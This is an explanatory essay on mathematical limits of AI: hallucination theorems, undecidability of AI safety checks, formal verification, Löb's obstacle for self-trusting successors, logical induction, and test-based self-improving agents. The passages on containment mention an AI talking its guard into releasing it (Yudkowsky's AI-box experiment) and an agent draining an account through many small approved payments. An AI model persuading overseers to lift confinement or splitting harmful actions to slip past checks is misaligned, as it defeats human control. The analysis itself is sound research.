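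The proof also depends on what counts as an error. Under the formal definition, "I don't know" is wrong whenever f gives some other answer. In their discussion, however, Xu and colleagues say that a model that never answers never hallucinates, while one that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". A calculator that correctly gives 11 for 3 + 8 also hallucinates in this sense, because we can define a world in which the right answer is 12.

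They accept that their theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about f from a database or another tool. For any single f of this kind, some program gives every answer correctly, because f is computable. The theorem shows that no single learner succeeds for every f.

### Infinitely many errors can be rare

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), Suzuki, He and colleagues accept the diagonal argument but deny that it explains the errors people encounter in practice. A model that was wrong about every prompt longer than a billion characters and right about all the others would make infinitely many errors, but hardly anyone would ever see one.

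With enough good training data and some knowledge of how long prompts tend to be, a suitable training method can provably make the probability of a hallucination as small as we like. This theorem contradicts the claim that errors cannot be reduced, but it doesn't show that reducing them is practical. It assumes nothing about the structure of language or of the truth, so in the worst case knowing the answer to one prompt doesn't help in answering another, and the training data must cover nearly all the prompts that people are likely to use. There are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters made of letters and spaces. Real models need far less data because real questions have patterns.

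### Rare facts and exam grades

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain false answers without using computability. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts with the base model, which has learned to imitate a large body of text but has had no further training. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often facts missing from the training data will turn up, using the share of facts that appear in the data exactly once. To imitate the data well, a base model has to give dates about as often as dates appear in the data, even for people it knows nothing about, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

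Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the base model's error rate on such facts is at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the data, E is the number of wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's overall confidence departs from the data. If s is 20%, E is 364, N is 100 million and δ is 0, the error rate is at least 18%. Unlike the diagonal argument, this theorem shows that errors can be frequent, but only for a particular kind of fact and a particular kind of model. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, for example, because it appears in the data many times.

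An earlier version of the theorem, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, used a stricter definition of a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that under this definition a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version separates valid answers from errors and allows "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all models must hallucinate. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a calculator and a question-and-answer database, and replies "I don't know" to anything else. It never gives a false answer, though it imitates ordinary text badly, so δ is large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise says that no model will ever answer every question correctly, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can decline to answer those.

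Later training could teach models to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for that answer. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns none, even a random guess at a birthday has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. On one test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini even though it made far more errors, getting more than three-quarters of its answers wrong.

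They propose telling the model in advance that a wrong answer loses, for example, nine points. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − 9(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is above 90%. This would not add to the model's knowledge, and a model that declined too often would be useless. But it would remove an incentive to guess when unsure, so the frequency of false answers depends partly on choices developers can change. False answers are still a practical problem. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that AI tools may be hallucinating less but still give wrong answers in very confident language.

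### Hallucination control and Gödel

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats a model's internal parts as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and competing to influence the answer. He proves that when the parts compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can guarantee an answer with all four of these desirable properties: it reports the parts' knowledge truthfully, adds no confidence that they did not supply, keeps every relevant part involved, and is the best answer their knowledge allows.

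In a second version, the parts give probabilities for the next token. Suppose that one part gives the token that comes next a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their penalties on the usual logarithmic measure are about 0.15 and 3.32 bits, an average of 1.74. If the model averages the two probabilities, it gives the token 0.5, for a penalty of only 1 bit. The combined forecast scores better than its parts do on average, which is why combining forecasts is often a good idea. Karpowicz treats such gaps as a sign of confidence that the parts did not supply, but a better score is not evidence that an answer is false.

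Karpowicz writes that his theorems do not show that the output must be false or that every model or query must fail. He adds that the size of the gap depends on how we divide the model into parts. In his example, a user asks about trade talks, and the model has no information about their outcome. It could reply that the two countries were negotiating but that it doesn't know the result. This reply is true and uses the information the model has. His only complaint is that users may find it unsatisfying.

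He also compares his results with Gödel's theorem, but only "as speculation to inspire future work". An earlier paper by Banerjee and colleagues used Gödel more directly and argued, in Karpowicz's summary, that a model cannot verify its answers because its training data are incomplete. But data are incomplete in the ordinary sense that some facts are missing, and a developer can add a missing fact, such as a birthday. Gödel's theorem is about statements that a formal system cannot settle, and it does not force a model to say anything false about them. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis. A model asked whether it is true can correctly reply that ZFC can neither prove nor disprove it.

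## Can a program decide whether an AI will behave safely?

No program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will cause harm. Developers don't need such a program if they run only systems that come with a proof of safety, because checking a proof is easy. Engineers already do this for some software with precise requirements. Nobody has done it for a general-purpose AI, partly because nobody knows how to formally define "safe" for a system that acts in the world.

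### Harm and the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) treats a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives a description D of the state of the world and acts on the world through its output. R can be any program. The paper looks for a test, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and returns "yes" exactly when running R on D would harm people. A control system could then block R if the test returned "yes" and otherwise let it run. The paper does not define harm, but assumes that the programming language has an instruction, HarmHumans(), that harms people and takes a finite time.

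Their proof that no such test exists is short.

1. Suppose Harm exists, and we want to know whether a program T halts on an input I.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then runs HarmHumans().
3. If T halts on I, HaltHarm goes on to harm people. If T never halts, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful instruction.
4. Harm would therefore tell us whether T halts on I, for any T and I. No program can do that, so Harm does not exist.

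The proof is a case of Rice's theorem, with "harms people" as the property. It rules out a test that is always right, but a control system can tolerate blocking some safe programs. If it blocks every program that contains HarmHumans(), it will correctly block HaltHarm when T halts. It will also block HaltHarm when T runs forever, which is a mistake, but nobody loses anything useful. The value of a cautious test like this depends on how many useful systems it rejects.

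### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

Alfonseca and colleagues apply their theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input, so checking the machine would include checking every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, replies that engineers only need to check the particular program they have written. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Developers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which collects arguments that nobody can contain an advanced AI, notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

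An AI that runs arbitrary programs can still have provable limits. Suppose an AI controls a building's water heater. It may run any program to choose a target temperature, but a final step sends the heater the lower of that number and 60 °C. The heater never receives a target above 60 °C, whatever the AI calculates and whether or not it finishes. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. The heater's AI may well be unpredictable in this sense, but the limit still holds.

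Rice's theorem also allows developers to write a program together with a proof that it is safe, and to run only programs with valid proofs. This policy will exclude some safe programs, because no sound formal system can prove the safety of every program that never takes a harmful step. Few useful programs are likely to be excluded, since according to CSER, writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. CSER adds that complex programs can still have consequences that nobody predicts in practice.

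### Machines that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) assume that someone has written a judge, a program that looks at an AI's input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. They accept that no verifier can decide for every AI whether the judge would approve all its outputs, because an AI could run the verifier on its own code and then do the opposite of what the verifier predicted. They therefore propose that developers assemble AI systems from parts already proved to have the required property, using only operations that preserve it.

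Their main example is the property of always stopping. Each layer of a neural network performs a fixed amount of calculation, so any finite stack of layers always stops. If the network's input has L bits, we can in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and show every output to the judge. Whether the network always satisfies the judge is therefore decidable, but checking every input can take far too much computation. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has only 400 bits, but there are about 10¹²⁰ such images.

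A proof can cover all the inputs without trying any of them. Melo and colleagues consider a network that should output the probability that a picture shows a cat. If its last step replaces any number below 0 with 0 and any number above 1 with 1, the output is always between 0 and 1. More generally, they suggest running the judge while the system is in use and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless default answer. Every output then passes the judge's test, although the system may become slower and less useful.

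They go too far in claiming that guaranteed stopping makes a system's other properties decidable. Consider a program that takes an even number above 2, tries all pairs of smaller primes, and reports whether any pair adds up to that number. It stops on every input, but proving that it always answers "yes" would prove Goldbach's conjecture. Because the program stops, we can check its output for any given input, but checking all its outputs also requires a limit on input size or a proof.

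Modern AI agents do not stop on their own either. A language model keeps writing until it produces an end marker, which may never come, so developers cap the length of its text. An agent runs the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which needs its own cap. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state, and also a reward that shrinks over time until continuing is no longer worthwhile. The counter guarantees that the system stops, whatever the model has learned. The shrinking reward works only if the system acts to maximise it. This assumes that a trained system pursues its intended objective, which is what they set out to verify.

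A system can also do harm before it stops, and outputs that are acceptable one at a time can be harmful together, as when an agent empties an account through many small payments. Melo and colleagues recognise that approving single outputs guarantees nothing about an agent that runs in a loop. They also accept that even when alignment is decidable, the answer may be "not aligned", and that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge.

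### All finite computers

Gumbau Mezquita argues that restricting AI to finite machines that always stop does not solve the problem. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no program can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether that sentence is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a set of computers and their connections.

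The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program, we can write a sentence that describes a table of its run, with one row for each step and a last row in which the program halts. Such a finite table exists if and only if the program halts. If we could decide whether the negation of the sentence is true in all finite structures, we would know whether the table exists, and so whether the program halts.

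Gumbau Mezquita concludes that we can in principle verify an AI on one particular computer by exhaustive search, but that no algorithm can certify its safety on every finite computer. He thinks an AGI needs the wider guarantee because it may change its own configuration. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem only rules out a method that works for every logical sentence, and a particular sentence may still have a short proof that covers structures of every size. For example, the heater's limit of 60 °C holds whether the AI runs on a phone or in a data centre.

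He also points out that checking some specifications is PSPACE-hard even on one computer, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This too is a worst-case result. He adds that some specifications have no subexponential method unless P equals PSPACE, but this doesn't follow. If P and PSPACE differ, these specifications have no polynomial-time method, but they could still have methods that are slower than polynomial and faster than exponential, like the 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026.

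### AI systems that modify themselves

His second group of results is about systems that rewrite their own code. A fixed, computable update rule Φ turns each program x into a new program Φ(x). Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain update rules, no program can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. Among other conditions, the rule must make at least one safe program unsafe, and its effect must depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written.

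He infers that even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after the next update. His own example shows that this does not follow. In it, "safe" means producing an answer for every input, and the update rule turns every program into one that answers at most one input. The updated program is therefore never safe, so if we know a system is safe now, we also know that the update will make it unsafe. The undecidable question is whether the system is safe now, which he assumes we know. The conclusion is true for some other update rules, but the theorem does not establish it.

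Gumbau Mezquita also holds that an algorithm can give a lasting certificate of safety only to a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. The heater is again a counterexample. If no update can alter the final step, the AI can go on rewriting the rest of its code forever, and the target will never exceed 60 °C. He accepts that the theorem does not apply if developers restrict which updates are possible, and says that this costs the system some of its capacity to improve itself. In the heater's case the cost is small, because the AI can still change everything about how it chooses a temperature. (It is harder for a system to approve a successor on the strength of the successor's own proofs.)

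Another of his theorems is about checkers that only observe a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. If such a checker accepts a system with a perfect record, it also accepts some system that behaves well on the observed inputs and badly on all the others. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone. He then claims that every checker that finishes must be limited in this way, unless it is itself an AGI that needs a supervisor. But a checker can read the code instead. Someone who reads the heater's final step can establish the limit for all inputs without observing any. A checker also doesn't have to be as capable as the system it checks. The programs that verified the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not have discovered it.

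He concedes in his conclusion that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe undetected is an empirical question, which no general theorem can answer.

### *The Alignment Trap*

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that it is logically impossible to make an AI perfectly safe through machine learning. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task. Yao argues that teaching a safety rule takes examples of every case it covers, and that producing these would require the list that developers cannot write. If this argument worked, machine learning could not teach an AI anything else either. But image classifiers recognise cats in photographs unlike any they were trained on, although nobody has listed every way a cat can look. They sometimes make mistakes, so the argument does give a reason to doubt guarantees that rest on examples alone.

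Yao supports the claim with five groups of theorems. The soundest is about verification. For any logical formula with m variables, one can build an AI that takes a setting of the variables as input and acts safely if the formula is true for that setting and unsafely if it is false. This AI is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ settings, and no polynomial-time method can determine this for every formula unless P equals NP. Allowing an error rate below 2⁻ᵐ makes no difference, because a single unsafe input gives an error rate of 2⁻ᵐ.

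This is correct, but it applies to the worst case among AI systems built from arbitrary formulas. For larger error rates, random tests are enough. If a system makes no errors in 459 random tests, we can be 99% confident that its error rate on inputs of that kind is below 1%. Yao thinks powerful systems will need an error rate of at most one in a billion, which would take about 4.6 billion error-free tests to establish with the same confidence. Yao also argues that a capable, misaligned system would seek out the rare bad cases, so good average performance would provide little reassurance. That is a strong objection to random testing, but not to a proof that covers every input.

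The geometric argument contains a mistake. Yao claims that the safe settings of a neural network's parameters have zero volume among all possible settings, so training will almost never find them. The proof uses a safety margin that changes continuously with the network's parameters, and a network counts as safe if its margin is at least ε. Yao then says that an arbitrarily small change in the parameters can always push the margin below ε. But if ε is 1 and a network's margin is 3, all small enough changes leave the margin above 1, because the margin changes continuously. The network is therefore surrounded by other safe networks, which together have positive volume. In Yao's simulation, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold. If the safe set had zero volume, the expected number would be zero.

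A related theorem, that training paths miss the safe settings, rests on the axiom that the safe set is extremely thin. A third argument is based on counting the 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that assign a yes-or-no answer to every 10-bit input. Yao assumes that only one of them is safe, but if the answer affected safety for only four of the 1,024 inputs, one function in 16 would be safe.

The other arguments are less formal. Yao says that learning about a one-in-a-million disaster takes more than a million real-world samples, but pilots practise for rare events such as engine failures in simulators. Yao also says that real-world safety rules contain more information than any network can store, but estimates neither quantity. Yao gives only an informal argument that training for capability generally works against safety, though this may be true of some systems.

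### Formally verified software

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a precise specification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of CompCert, a verified compiler for most of the C programming language. Such projects have been rare because even experts find the proofs slow to write and easy to get wrong, as Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* explains.

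AI has made the proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Google's OSS-Fuzz project had already tested these libraries with short test programs that feed them large numbers of generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these test programs never crash, misuse memory or fail an internal check on any input under 64 MB. There are more than 2^(500,000,000) such inputs, too many to test one by one.

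OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 per compiled program. While constructing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed, including a serious memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever crash, but Claude still proved that these OSS-Fuzz libraries never do. The result also weakens Alfonseca and colleagues' argument that formal verification can't contain a superintelligence because it works only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs". The libraries are ordinary software that people wrote without such proofs in mind. They are still far simpler than a large AI system, and never crashing is a modest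 requirement that a program could meet even if it turned every photograph black.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof covers only the part of a system that the specification describes. For the OSS-Fuzz libraries, it applies to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. A post on kirancodes.me describes a bug in lean-zip, a compression program with proofs in Lean. A 156-byte file whose header listed several exabytes of data made the program run out of memory and crash. The proofs covered compression and decompression, but not the code that reads the header. A second bug was in the software that runs Lean programs. The proofs were still valuable. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the finding that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program's own code.

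Specifications can also be wrong, or narrower than they sound. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that the developers of HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, twice found mistakes in its specifications during nine years of use and had to change both the code and the proofs. AI Engineer describes a proof that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original. The theorem covers only data smaller than one gibibyte, a condition that the plain-language version leaves out.

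As AI takes over writing proofs, people can concentrate on these weak points. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how AI agents there write proofs for cryptographic code already in test versions of Windows, while people review the specifications. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make.

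### Writing down "safe"

A published standard defines the correct output of cryptographic code for every input, but no such standard exists for "does not harm people". Both the impossibility proofs and the proposals for avoiding them start from a definition that nobody has written. Alfonseca and colleagues assume an instruction that causes harm, Melo and colleagues assume a judge, and Gumbau Mezquita assumes a set of safe behaviours.

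Whether an output is harmful often depends on what happens after it leaves the computer. The same table of lethal doses can help a nurse prevent an accident or help someone commit a murder. A formal definition of harm would therefore have to include a model of who reads the output and what they do next. A proof of safety would apply only to that model, so if the model left out something important, the AI could cause harm without violating the specification.

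Developers can formalise narrower properties. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified several properties of neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. For example, they proved that a network never gives a certain kind of bad advice when the other aircraft is within a specified range of distances, angles and speeds. They also showed that verifying such networks is NP-hard in general, but each of these networks had only 300 artificial neurons, and its inputs were a few numbers with a clear physical meaning. A language model has billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to describe all dangerous requests in terms of the numbers it receives.

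It is easier to prove things about the ordinary software around a general-purpose AI than about the AI itself. Developers could prove that an agent can reach the internet only through one monitored channel, that it cannot edit its own logs, or that every payment above $100 waits for a person's approval. Like the heater's final step, these limits do not depend on how capable the AI is, provided that the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. But they do not guarantee that the person approving a payment will decide well. Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who played a confined AI in a text chat and persuaded the person guarding it to let it out.

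## Can a reasoner prove that its own reasoning can be trusted?

A reasoner that relies on one consistent formal system cannot prove, within that system, that everything the system proves is true. It therefore cannot approve a successor merely because the successor will act only on proofs in the same system. This is a problem for any AI meant to improve itself by proving that each change is for the better. Reasoners that use probabilities can trust themselves in a weaker sense. The self-improving systems built so far rely on tests instead of proofs.

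### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. It starts with an ordinary method for acting in the world, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the computer, the program's initial code, and what its designers know about its environment. They also include a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect in its lifetime.

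The proof searcher looks for a proof that switching to some new code now would bring more utility than keeping the current code. When it finds one, the machine runs the new code, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The searcher tests short programs that write proofs. In round i, a program of L bits may run for 2ⁱ⁻ᴸ steps, so a 20-bit program gets one step in round 20 and 1,024 steps in round 30. If that program needs t steps to write a proof, the whole search takes at most about 4 million × t steps, however hard the theorem is. But the factor of 4 million doubles with each extra bit of program length, and for a 100-bit program it is about 5 × 10³⁰. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can replace the searcher too, once it has proved that this is worthwhile.

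He calls the machine's changes globally optimal because the alternative to switching now is to keep searching, which might turn up a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better must therefore take all those later rewrites into account. The new code may still not be the best possible program, and the machine may never find anything to change. The guarantee also assumes that the axioms are consistent and describe the world accurately.

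Some improvements would be easy to prove. Suppose the machine starts with a very general method that has a long set-up phase, in a world where pressing a lever always earns a reward. A short proof could show that it should abandon the set-up and press the lever. But because of incompleteness, the machine must ignore any improvement that its axioms are too weak to prove, and Schmidhuber notes that in some contrived environments it can never prove that any change is useful. With limited time, it also misses improvements whose proofs are too long. He isn't worried, because he thinks that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This is doubtful, since people often try out changes and adopt them without being able to prove that they are improvements.

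### Löb's theorem

For a formal system F and a statement P, the conditional "if F proves P, then P" means that a proof of P in F would be right. In 1955 Martin Löb proved that if F has enough arithmetic, it can prove this conditional only when it can also prove P itself (Löb's theorem).

The proof supposes that F proves "if F proves P, then P", and goes as follows.

1. Gödel's diagonal lemma gives a sentence S that F proves to be equivalent to "if F proves S, then P".
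2. F can now reason about its own proofs. If F proves S, then F also proves "if F proves S, then P". F can check the proof of S, so F also proves "F proves S". From these two results, F proves P.
3. By the initial supposition, P is then true. So F has shown that if F proves S, then P. This is equivalent to S, so F has proved S.
4. F can check this proof of S too, so it proves "F proves S". Together with step 3, this gives a proof of P.

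Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. If F proves that it never proves 0 = 1, then it also proves "if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because a conditional is true when its first half is false. By Löb's theorem, F then proves 0 = 1, so F is inconsistent.

### The obstacle to trusting a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed what this means for AI agents that build successors much like themselves. They called these "tiling" agents because the pattern repeats. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that such an agent would trust its successors if it could prove that whatever they conclude will be true. An agent's inability to prove this is known as the Löbian obstacle.

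Suppose an agent controls the gates of a dam and changes them only after proving in F that the change will not flood the town below. It wants to hand control to a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't predict which settings the successor will choose, because working them out in advance would make the successor pointless. All it knows is that the successor will choose only settings that F proves safe. To conclude that the town will be safe, the agent must prove, for every setting, "if F proves that this setting is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, F proves this only for settings it already proves safe.

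Even if the agent has a proof that opening the gates fully would flood the town, it cannot prove that its successor won't open them fully. If F is inconsistent, the successor could find a "proof" that doing so is safe, and F cannot prove its own consistency.

If the agent sees a particular proof, it can check the proof and accept the conclusion. But then it has to stay in charge and check every decision. It could also approve the successor on grounds unrelated to the successor's reasoning, such as a mechanical stop that limits how far the gates can open.

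Schmidhuber's machine faces the same difficulty. He gives doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher as an example of an improvement that may be easy to prove. If the benefit comes from finding rewrites sooner, the machine has to prove that those rewrites will be good. It can show that it will make a rewrite only after proving that the rewrite is good, but in general it can't conclude from this that the rewrite will be good without the principle that Löb's theorem rules out.

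### Chains of weaker systems

A stronger system can justify trust in a weaker one. Let F₀ be the original system, and let F₁ be F₀ plus axioms stating that whatever F₀ proves is true. F₂ extends F₁ in the same way, and F₃ extends F₂. An agent that uses F₃ can then build a successor that uses F₂, and so on down the sequence.

| Agent | System it uses | Strongest system it can trust in a successor |
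|---|---|---|
| First | F₃ | F₂ |
| Second | F₂ | F₁ |
| Third | F₁ | F₀ |
| Fourth | F₀ | None of these |

Each agent can prove less than the one that built it. If F₀ is Peano arithmetic, the third agent can prove Goodstein's theorem but the fourth cannot. The chain must also end. Starting with F₁₀₀ allows 100 successors, and numbering the systems with infinite ordinals still gives a finite chain, because a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever.

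Benja Fallenstein found a partial repair in which every agent uses the same system. The system's axioms mention a whole number κ without giving its value. One axiom states that if κ is at least 1 and the system proves a statement about κ, then that statement is true of κ − 1. The agent at the dam now has to prove that the town will be safe for κ days.

1. The agent checks for itself that the town will be safe today, and plans to hand over to its successor tomorrow.
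2. The successor will act only on a proof that the town will be safe for κ days from tomorrow.
3. By the extra axiom, the town will be safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. Adding today makes κ days, which is what the agent had to prove. (If κ is 0, there was nothing to prove.)

The successor can use the same argument to approve its own successor, so the axioms never get weaker. They are also safe to use if the original system is sound, because they are true when κ is 0, and if they are true for one value of κ, they are true for the next. Whatever the system proves about κ therefore holds for every whole number. Anyone who accepts this argument can conclude that the town will be safe forever, but no agent in the chain can use the extra axiom to conclude this, because the axiom lets it prove safety for only κ days.

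### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that does not require certainty has an easier task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dam has a 2% chance of flooding the town each year under the present agent and, if F is consistent, a 0.5% chance under its successor. If the agent thinks there is a 0.1% chance that F is inconsistent, the successor is clearly the better choice, even if an inconsistent F would make a flood certain.

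*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. One contributor to the Alignment Forum thread *seeking collaborators* has given up on repairing the logical approach, because the probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious.

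The agent still needs a sensible way to arrive at a figure like 0.1%. Ordinary probability theory does not provide one for mathematical statements, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone who is certain of the axioms would already have to be certain of the digit.

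### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Every day the reasoner sets new prices, a theorem prover releases more theorems, and traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices.

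A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and the theorem prover proves it on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day risks at most $5 before the proof appears, and gains 50 cents every day after that. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no trader can exploit, provided that a program can compute the trader's orders in polynomial time.

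Traders can also make money from statements that a system can never prove. Suppose the system proves "A or B" but can prove neither A nor B separately, and a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true. If a share in A costs 20 cents and a share in B costs 30, a trader can buy both for 50 cents. At least one statement is true, so together the shares are worth at least $1. A logical inductor must therefore give sensible probabilities to independent statements too.

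The pricing algorithm adds one trader each day from a list of all the efficient traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines them into one large trader. On day n it looks for prices at which this large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the total gain never exceeds $1. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which economists also used to show that a public forecast can come true. The theorem applies because Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices.

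The inductor can assign reasonable probabilities to statements long before the theorem prover settles them. If some fast program generates a list of theorems, the inductor's probability for the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if the proofs grow so long that the theorem prover falls further behind. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

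### What a logical inductor believes about itself

A logical inductor can assign prices to sentences about its own prices. One such sentence is "the price of this sentence on day n will be below 80 cents". If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it, but if the price were 80 cents or more, the sentence would be false and they would sell. As n grows, the price on day n approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be below 80 cents.

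The inductor also trusts its future beliefs. Suppose it now finds a statement unlikely, and we ask it how likely the statement would be if the inductor later became more than 95% sure of it. In the long run, its answer is at least about 95%. This resembles the principle that Löb's theorem rules out, with "will be more than 95% sure of" in place of "proves".

The principle holds because it is only approximate. Garrabrant and colleagues blur the threshold slightly, so that a probability just above 95% counts only partly. With a sharp threshold of 50%, the principle would fail for the sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below 50%". If the later probability is 50% or more, the sentence is false, and the inductor knows this.

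A logical inductor's trust in the consistency of its own axioms is more limited. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. For large n, a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic assigns a probability close to 1 on day n to the statement that no proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic has f(n) symbols or fewer. Each of these statements can be proved in Peano arithmetic by checking every proof up to that length, so for fast-growing f the inductor correctly predicts the result of a calculation it has no time to run.

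However, Peano arithmetic cannot prove or disprove the statement that it contains no contradiction of any length, so the inductor's probability for this statement approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1. That value need not be high.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a program could pass the limited test by assuming that every system is consistent until it finds a contradiction. But such a program might go on assuming that an inconsistent system is consistent for a very long time. A logical inductor learns to recognise inconsistent systems early. If a fast program lists such systems, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the nth one being inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, however long the shortest contradictions are.

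### The cost of logical induction

Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, a logical inductor can be run as a program, but it is far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". The algorithm finds its prices by brute force. If the traders bet on 100 statements, there are about 10²⁰⁰ possible lists of prices in whole cents, and checking one list can require going through 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of true and false. The algorithm also cannot focus on the question that someone wants answered.

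A logical inductor's guarantees are about the long run. No program can compute, for every theorem and every threshold below 100%, a day after which the inductor's probability for that theorem stays above the threshold, because such a program would let us decide which statements are provable. A logical inductor also remains one if its probabilities on any finite number of days are replaced with nonsense. So if an agent had to decide today whether to approve a successor, the theory would give no assurance that today's probabilities were any good.

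### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proofs with tests. They think most changes to an AI system can't, in practice, be proved beneficial. This is mainly because nobody has axioms that describe the effects of such changes, rather than because of incompleteness. For example, a new testing tool may help a coding agent or confuse it, depending partly on how the agent's language model was trained.

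Their system starts with one coding agent, made of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats three steps.

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

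The third step keeps poor agents because their features may be useful later. Without an archive, the search could get stuck on a design that no single change improves.

After 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems in existing software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language models did not change, so the gains came from changes to the software around them, such as better editing tools. The system did worse when the original agent made all the changes or when each agent could build only on the latest version.

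Chance can make test scores misleading. If 80 agents could each solve 20% of tasks and each attempted ten, there would be a 93% chance that at least one solved half or more. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by testing agents on ten tasks first, then testing the more promising ones on further tasks.

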